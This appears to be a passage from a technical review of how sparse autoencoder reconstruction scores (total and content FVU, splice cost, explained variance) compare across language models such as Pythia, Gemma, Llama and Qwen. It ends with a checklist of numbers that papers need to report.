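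The approximation also breaks down for large errors. Training Qwen's SAE without large tokens raised its content FVU from 0.32 to 253, but the model's loss with the SAE's reconstructions rose only from 2.50 to 2.87. Most of that error falls on a few spike tokens, and the loss doesn't grow in proportion to it.

### Nine models in order of damage

Delisle and Tan measured splice cost for one standard SAE per model on 256 validation sequences. The table lists the models in order of splice cost, along with their FVUs from the earlier nine-model table, with ranks in brackets. The percentages are the splice cost divided by the intact loss.

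| Model | Splice cost (nats) | Rise in loss | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0804 | 2.8% | 0.0667 (9) | 0.217 (5) |
| GPT-2 | 0.0805 | 2.0% | 0.0044 (2) | 0.141 (2) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0886 | 2.9% | 0.0467 (8) | 0.208 (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0893 | 3.3% | 0.0083 (3) | 0.255 (7) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.108 | 3.4% | 0.0086 (4) | 0.227 (6) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 4.6% | 0.00037 (1) | 0.330 (9) |
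| Pythia-160M | 0.159 | 4.0% | 0.0103 (5) | 0.149 (3) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.176 | 3.9% | 0.0204 (7) | 0.113 (1) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 8.0% | 0.0128 (6) | 0.284 (8) |

Neither total FVU nor content FVU ranks the models by damage to their predictions. Gemma-2-9B has the highest total FVU and the lowest splice cost, though its lead over GPT-2 is too small to be meaningful. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU and the second-highest splice cost. The rank correlation with splice cost is −0.08 for total FVU and 0.15 for content FVU. The paper does not report these correlations, which are calculated here from the nine rows above. With nine models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to stand out from chance.

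When the loss increase from splicing is divided by the intact loss, its correlation with content FVU rises to 0.47 and its correlation with total FVU falls to −0.17. Someone who already preferred content FVU could report this percentage version as moderate support, while someone who preferred total FVU could restrict the comparison to the four Pythia models, where total FVU's rank correlation with the loss increase in nats is 0.8 and content FVU's is 0.2. Both results come from too few models to be worth much.

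The likelier explanation for the disagreement is that the models differ in sensitivity to reconstruction error. Dividing splice cost by content FVU gives about 0.0035 nats per percentage point of unexplained content variance in Llama and Qwen, and 0.0156 in Pythia-70M, 4.5 times as much. Content FVU varies only 2.9-fold across the nine models, so differences in sensitivity can outweigh differences in reconstruction. Differences in how the models split text into tokens probably don't explain the disagreement, because the number of predictions ranges only from 17,558 to 18,097 across the models.

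Content FVU may still measure content error well despite the weak correlations. Pythia-70M's SAE may well reconstruct a larger share of the content than the other eight SAEs, while the model's predictions are more sensitive to the remaining error. But if fidelity means having a small effect on the language model, neither score is suitable for comparing these nine models.

### Comparisons within one model

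The scores are more informative when the language model stays the same, because its sensitivities don't change. Bypassing PC1 lowered both splice cost and content FVU in all nine models. In Qwen, splice cost fell 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, while content FVU fell 34%. Models with larger percentage drops in content FVU also tended to have larger ones in splice cost, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (again calculated from the published figures).

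This is good evidence that reconstruction scores can track damage within a model, but it doesn't favour content FVU over total FVU. Both scores fall by almost the same percentage under bypass, because the standard SAEs already make almost no error along PC1. Choosing between the scores requires a case where they move in opposite directions, which happens in three cases with whitening. The table shows the changes from a standard to a whitened SAE, averaged over three training runs and measured on 64 sequences.

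| Model | Total FVU | Content FVU | Loss with reconstructions (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +13% | −1.6% | +0.022 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +5% | −1.4% | +0.007 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +142% | −39% | −0.040 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +12% | +1.2% | −0.001 |

The loss tracks content FVU in Qwen and total FVU in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, though the change in Pythia-1.4B is small. Gemma's loss barely changes, although both scores get worse.

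GPT-2 gives the clearest evidence that error along PC1 can matter. Its whitened SAE and its bypass SAE with the same number of coefficients have nearly identical content FVUs (0.1343), but the loss is 0.020 nats higher with the whitened one, about a quarter of the total loss increase from splicing in the standard SAE. The small error that whitening leaves along PC1 may account for the gap, although whitening also changes how error is spread over the other directions. Qwen's whitened SAE leaves the same fraction of PC1 unexplained but, as noted earlier, has no such gap in loss. A rule that always ignores PC1 error or always counts it in full would therefore be wrong for some models.

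Gao and colleagues found a much closer relationship when they fixed sparsity and varied only the size of the autoencoder. Squared error then had a clean power-law relationship with both KL divergence and the increase in loss when reconstructions replaced the model's activations. But at a given squared error, their TopK SAEs raised the loss less than SAEs with other activation functions, and the trend could break when they changed k after training. So even within one language model, a conversion from reconstruction error to damage holds only for one way of building the SAE.

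Equal damage to predictions doesn't guarantee equally faithful activations, either. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares ordinary SAEs with ones trained to preserve the language model's output instead of the activation. At layer 6, the two kinds raised the loss by 0.144 and 0.145 nats, and the output-trained SAE used 27.5 active features per token instead of 69.4. But the output-trained SAE left the activations in later layers much further from the originals. That difference matters to an interpretability researcher who wants to know what the original activations contain, and the increase in loss doesn't measure it.

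### Three Pythia models and a rising R-squared

The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (February 2026), one person's unreviewed work, directly tested whether variance explained and damage to the model's predictions can diverge as a model grows. The main experiment used 36 TopK SAEs, covering Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M at three depths and six values of k. A second experiment added Pythia-160M at the middle depth only, with four values of k. Each SAE had a dictionary 32 times as wide as the activation and was trained on 10 million tokens. The evaluation used 200 held-out sequences of 256 tokens.

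The table shows the middle-layer results at k = 8 from the second experiment. The log's R-squared is the same quantity as FVE. Relative error is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation, averaged over tokens. The last column gives the rise in loss as a percentage of the intact loss.

| Model | R-squared | Relative error | Cosine similarity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
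| Pythia-70M | 0.810 | 0.506 | 0.856 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.907 | 0.485 | 0.869 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.961 | 0.574 | 0.809 | 73% |

From the smallest model to the largest, R-squared rises from 0.81 to 0.96 even though relative error and loss both get worse. This happens because variance grows faster than squared error. In the main experiment's matching runs, squared error per token grew from 43.7 in Pythia-70M to 161.3 in Pythia-410M, a factor of 3.7, while variance per token grew from 227 to 4,131, a factor of 18. The unexplained fraction of variance in Pythia-410M is therefore a fifth of that in Pythia-70M.

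Cosine similarity and relative error, which are recommended in the log over R-squared for these layers, don't reliably track the loss. Pythia-160M has the best relative error and cosine in the table, yet its loss rises more than Pythia-70M's. At k = 32, it again has the highest cosine of the three models and the largest percentage rise in loss. If relative error divides by the full length of the activation, a large mean offset would lower it just as it lowers the uncentred error.

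The evidence that the larger model's predictions are damaged more is weak. At k = 8, the 95% interval for the rise in loss is 52–77% for Pythia-70M and 60–91% for Pythia-410M, and in this three-model experiment the intervals overlap at every k. In the main experiment, the damage was greater for the larger model at all six values of k. That consistency is some evidence, but all six comparisons used the same two language models, with one training run per SAE.

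The ordering may also result from dividing by the intact loss. The rises of 63% for Pythia-70M and 73% for Pythia-410M are equal in nats if Pythia-70M's intact loss is about 16% higher than Pythia-410M's. On Delisle and Tan's text, Pythia-70M's intact loss is 15% higher than Pythia-160M's and 42% higher than Pythia-1.4B's. Pythia-410M is between Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B in size, so its SAE could easily have done no more damage in nats than Pythia-70M's. According to the log, differences in intact loss can affect comparisons between models.

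Training length matters even more. At k = 32 with 10 million training tokens, the loss rose by 26.9% in Pythia-70M and 28.6% in Pythia-410M. In the longer runs mentioned earlier, which used ten times as much training data, Pythia-410M had the smaller rise. For k = 8, the log includes a longer run only for Pythia-70M. Five times as much training data cut the rise in loss from 66% to 33%, while R-squared improved only from 0.81 to 0.86. Without a matching run for Pythia-410M, it is unknown whether the larger model would still do worse at k = 8 after longer training.

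## How far published comparisons between models can be trusted

Researchers can compare language models without training new autoencoders by scoring public SAEs on the same text. Delisle and Tan did this with 44 SAEs from four releases, using Wikipedia text in 128-token contexts. Their scores allow several reasonable comparisons between models, and some of the conclusions depend on whether the score includes PC1.

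### Released SAEs for Gemma, Llama and GPT-2

Gemma Scope includes an SAE for layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, halfway through the model, with 16,384 features and about 35 active per token. Its total FVU is 0.249. The Llama Scope SAE for the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, discussed earlier, has a total FVU of 0.371 with 32 active features, so it leaves 49% more of the variance unexplained. But content FVU, which leaves out PC1, is 0.386 for Gemma and 0.378 for Llama, so the gap nearly disappears on that measure.

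Content FVU is 1.56 times total FVU for the Gemma SAE and 1.02 times for the Llama SAE, so PC1 must hold at least 36% of Gemma's variance and at least 2% of Llama's. Delisle and Tan left out start, end and padding tokens for both models, which removes almost all of Llama's dominant direction but only part of Gemma's. The ratio of content FVU to total FVU hardly depends on the SAE. It is 1.555 for all four Gemma SAEs at this layer, although their dictionaries range from 16,384 to 131,072 features and their active features from 35 to 127.

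The comparison of content FVU, which is nearly a tie, isn't perfectly fair either, because the Llama dictionary is twice as large. Interpolating between the four Gemma SAEs suggests that doubling the dictionary lowers content FVU by about 7% at a fixed number of active features. With Llama's dictionary size and 32 active features, Gemma's content FVU would be about 0.37, or 3% below Llama's. Differences in training between the two releases could easily explain a gap that small.

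The table gives the ratio of content to total FVU for each release.

| Release | Language models | Range of ratios | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B | 1.04–1.56 | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B | 1.35–2.20 | 2.1 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.02–1.06 | 1.02 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2, on normalized activations | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Gemma Scope's scores need correction at the middle layers, where the ratios are 1.25 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.56 for Gemma-2-9B. The median ratio is only 1.05 because the early and late layers have ratios close to 1.

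In Gemma-3-1B, the effect is large enough to reverse the model's ranking against Gemma-2-2B. An SAE at layer 13 of Gemma-3-1B, with 65,536 features and 60 active features per token, has a total FVU of 0.113. An SAE of the same size at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 74 active features, has a total FVU of 0.177. But content FVU is higher for Gemma-3-1B, at 0.248 compared with 0.220 for Gemma-2-2B. Interpolating to 60 active features puts Gemma-2-2B's content FVU at about 0.23, which is still slightly lower than Gemma-3-1B's.

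OpenAI's SAEs have a low ratio only because Delisle and Tan measured it on normalized activations. For a GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 on normalized activations and 10.9 in the original units. The OpenAI SAE with 32,768 features has a total FVU of 0.177 on normalized activations. If its content FVU is about the same in both spaces, its total FVU in the original units would be roughly 0.017. Compared with the Llama Scope SAE at 0.371, GPT-2 would look either twice or 22 times as easy to reconstruct, depending on a preprocessing step that a results table may not mention.

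### Scores as a share of each model's ceiling

Some researchers avoid comparing raw scores by dividing each model's score by the best score that an SAE reached on that model. Ognev and colleagues did this for SharedSAE, their shared dictionary for four models. They took the best scores from dedicated SAEs, each trained for one model. The 96.6% mentioned earlier is SharedSAE's mean FVE (0.803) divided by the dedicated SAEs' mean FVE (0.831).

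Let V be a model's total variance, E_s the shared dictionary's squared error and E_d the dedicated SAE's. The share of the ceiling is

$$\frac{1 - E_s/V}{1 - E_d/V} = \frac{V - E_s}{V - E_d} = 1 - \frac{E_s - E_d}{V - E_d}$$

Any error that both SAEs leave, such as unstructured noise, cancels out of this share, so a model with noisy activations is not at a disadvantage. The scale of the activations also cancels.

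Dividing the variance explained by a shared SAE by the variance explained by a dedicated one doesn't cancel out variance that both explain easily. Suppose the dedicated SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained and the shared one leaves 40%. The ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. If we add a dominant direction with nine times as much variance as everything else, and both SAEs reconstruct it exactly, the unexplained fractions fall to 2% and 4%. The ratio rises to 0.96/0.98, or 98%, though the shared SAE still makes twice the error.

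Dividing the unexplained fractions instead gives E_s/E_d, which is 2 in both cases because V cancels. This ratio has the opposite weakness, because noise that neither SAE can reconstruct adds to both errors and pulls the ratio towards 1. The two measures are more informative together, so the table shows both, along with the rise in KL divergence. Both are calculated from the published scores, using the results in which each model chooses its own active features.

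| Model | Dedicated FVE | Shared FVE | Share of ceiling | Rise in unexplained variance | Rise in KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.838 | 0.804 | 95.9% | 21% | 66% |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.807 | 0.794 | 98.4% | 7% | 10% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.812 | 0.795 | 97.9% | 9% | 6% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.868 | 0.821 | 94.6% | 36% | 19% |

The headline figure of 96.6% is correct, but it makes the loss from sharing a dictionary look smaller and more even across models than it is. The shares of their ceilings that the models keep differ by less than four percentage points, yet sharing raises the unexplained variance five times as much in Gemma-3 as in Llama-3.2. Qwen3 keeps 96% of its ceiling while its KL divergence rises by two-thirds.

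Gemma-3 has the highest ceiling of the four models, which is weak evidence that its activations are the easiest to reconstruct. If the ratio of 2.2 from the middle layer of Gemma-3-1B also held for these activations, Gemma-3's content FVU would be about 0.29 instead of 0.132. Ranking the four models would also require ratios for the other three.

Token selection also affects the ceilings. The four models split text differently, so Ognev and colleagues divide it into windows that all four tokenizers can reproduce exactly, and take each model's activation at the last token of each window. This ensures that the models have read the same text, which most cross-model comparisons don't do, but it excludes tokens in the middle of a window. Comparing the ceilings also requires knowing whether the evaluation includes start tokens, since these can raise w1 from almost nothing to over 90%.

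A ceiling also depends on how much the SAEs that set it were trained. The paper gives a second set of dedicated FVEs, from 0.783 to 0.825, apparently for SAEs with the same training budget as the shared dictionary. Compared with those, the shared dictionary would keep 99.8% of the mean FVE, and 101% of the FVE for Llama-3.2.

The choice of method can also change which model scores highest. SPARC is an earlier shared-dictionary method that scales its inputs to unit length. When features are selected separately for each model, its FVE is only 0.25 on Gemma-3, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 on the other three models. Gemma-3 has the highest score with dedicated SAEs but by far the lowest with SPARC, so neither score measures a property of the language model alone.

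### Whether larger models are harder to reconstruct

Published claims disagree about how model size affects reconstruction. Gao and colleagues, as described earlier, found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same normalized error at k = 32. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* that "the larger the language model, the better the reconstruction performance".

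The second claim rests on three public SAEs, for the last layers of Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small and for layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers compared mean squared errors without dividing by the variance. On short prompts about months, the errors were 471 for Pythia-70M, 58 for GPT-2 and 44 for Gemma. The researchers had first moved clusters of SAE codes apart to study their geometry, so these weren't ordinary reconstructions. When they moved the clusters farther apart, Pythia's error on the same prompts fell to 248.

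Even the ranking of the models by error depends on how the errors are averaged. The pseudocode takes the mean over all coordinates, of which Pythia has 512, GPT-2 has 768 and Gemma has 2,304. Multiplying each mean by the model's width gives total squared errors of about 241,000 for Pythia, 45,000 for GPT-2 and 102,000 for Gemma. GPT-2 then has the smallest error, and error no longer falls steadily with model size. Neither measure corrects for differences in activation scale.

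The researchers themselves attribute the trend to sparsity, since the Gemma SAE activates a larger fraction of its features than the other two. If so, model size isn't the cause. The fractions they report also look wrong, because the Pythia figure, 0.00026% of 32,768 features, is less than a tenth of a feature per token. The comparison leaves nearly every confound uncontrolled, including scale, variance, layer, dictionary size and number of active features, so it provides no real evidence against Gao and colleagues.

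The finding by Gao and colleagues is better controlled because the SAEs share a design and a value of k. Scaling activations to unit length also stops spikes from dominating the score, so PC1 is a less likely explanation than it would be for raw activations. But three confounds remain: a k of 32 is a smaller fraction of a wider activation's dimensions, the variance may be spread over more directions in larger models, and a different average cosine between activations would change the score's denominator.

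The Gemma Scope SAEs are a useful check because one team trained them for two sizes of the same model family. The table uses Delisle and Tan's scores for SAEs with 16,384 features at similar relative depths.

| Depth | Model and layer | Active features | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 38 | 0.226 | 0.238 |
| Early | Gemma-2-9B, layer 9 | 58 | 0.264 | 0.274 |
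| Middle | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 42 | 0.245 | 0.305 |
| Middle | Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 35 | 0.249 | 0.386 |
| Late | Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 38 | 0.290 | 0.301 |
| Late | Gemma-2-9B, layer 35 | 61 | 0.294 | 0.308 |

The larger model has the higher content FVU at all three depths, even though its early and late SAEs use over 50% more active features. In the middle layers, the two models have almost the same total FVU, but content FVU is 27% higher in the larger one. About a fifth of that gap comes from the larger model's SAE having fewer active features.

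This agrees with Gao and colleagues, and it shows that a dominant direction can hide a difference between models as well as create one. It doesn't establish that Gemma-2-9B's activations are inherently harder to decompose, because its dictionaries have only 4.6 features per dimension, compared with 7.1 for Gemma-2-2B, and the number of active features doesn't grow in proportion to width.

### Trained and untrained models

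A model with random weights has learned nothing, so it can help test what a reconstruction score measures. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on trained and randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 features per dimension, with 32 features active at a time. In many settings, reconstruction scores were similar for trained and randomized models.

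The researchers also ran a control that replaced every token's embedding with fresh random noise, so a repeated word had a different vector each time. Explained variance was often far lower in the control. This suggests that the high scores in randomized models depend on the regularity of the text. In those models, the same word always starts from the same vector, and an SAE can learn that vector even if the language model has computed nothing useful. At 64 features per dimension, the SAE for Pythia-6.9B has about 262,000 features, five times the number of tokens in Pythia's vocabulary.

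A separate measure supports this explanation. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity is spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models, it tended to stay low, meaning that features responded to one or a few tokens. SAEs can therefore explain similar amounts of variance in both while finding different kinds of features.

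PC1 makes equal scores even harder to interpret. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance (w1) reaches 93% at layer 3 after training but is at most 5% in untrained copies. If an SAE leaves 5% of the total variance unexplained in both models, that error is about 5% of the variance outside PC1 in the untrained model but could be as much as 71% in the trained one. Longer texts would lower the trained model's w1 and narrow this gap. Until someone compares the two models on content FVU, we can't conclude from similar totals that training leaves the difficulty of reconstruction unchanged.

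The choice of random model also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that models randomized to keep the trained weights' mean and variance resembled trained models more closely than the original untrained checkpoints did. They suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights. The increase in prediction loss when reconstructions replace activations can't settle the question, because a randomized model already predicts text so badly that the replacement hardly changes its loss.

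Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, draw a stronger conclusion from a similar result. Their SAEs for the attention and feed-forward outputs of Pythia-70M explain 80–90% of the variance, and the SAEs for the untrained model explain about the same fraction. They infer that training only gives the activations a structure better suited to generating language, and doesn't make them more statistically regular.

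To show that the untrained activations are already regular, they estimate that an SAE with 32 active features could explain at most 6.35% of the variance in 512 independent Gaussian numbers. But this assumes that the SAE mostly keeps an arbitrary 32 of the numbers. Keeping the 32 largest in absolute value, which takes only 1,024 of their SAE's features, would explain about 32%. The SAEs still explain far more than that, so the activations, which include the recurring vectors of common words, clearly aren't fresh Gaussian noise.

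The inference about training is weaker, because an SAE that stores frequent tokens and one that finds grammatical features could both explain 85% of the variance. The evaluation also used text from the SAEs' own training data, which favours an SAE that has stored common vectors. These are sublayer outputs, so the result may not hold for the residual stream.

In the same paper, the SAEs for attention queries and keys explained an exceptionally high share of the variance, yet Solinsky and Pakhomov found them of no use for studying grammar. They suspect that these vectors contain less information. A simpler contributing cause of the high scores may be that each query or key in Pythia-70M has only 64 dimensions. If the SAEs used 32 active features there too, they had one for every two dimensions.

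### What a paper needs to report

Most of the problems above would be easy to detect if papers reported a few more numbers. Nearly all of these come from the activations and reconstructions that researchers already have when they compute FVU, so reporting them requires no new SAEs. A reader checking a comparison between models needs the following for each model:

- The formula for the score, including whether it divides pooled sums or averages per-token ratios, and which text supplied the mean.
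- The space in which the error was measured. If the SAE normalizes its input, the score should also appear in the original units.
- The source and length of the texts, how they were packed into contexts, whether they had start tokens, and which tokens the evaluation left out. A length cutoff should come with the percentage of tokens it removed.
- The mean squared error, the total variance and the squared length of the mean. These three numbers are enough to calculate both FVU and the uncentred error, or to replace one model's denominator with another's.
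- The share of variance outside PC1, to at least two significant figures, and the unexplained fraction along PC1.
- The error of a PCA reconstruction with the same number of components as the SAE has active features, and preferably the variance and error along each principal component.
- The activation width, the layer and the total number of layers, the dictionary size, the amount of training data, and the number of active features on the evaluation text. The name of a release is not a reliable guide to the last of these. One Gemma Scope SAE labelled 107 had 118 active features in Delisle and Tan's evaluation.
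- The intact loss and the loss with reconstructions, both in nats, along with the KL divergence. Loss recovered can be calculated from these if the paper also gives the loss for its baseline.
- The spread of scores across several training runs, and results for at least two values of k and two training lengths, so that readers can see whether the ranking of the models survives a change in either.
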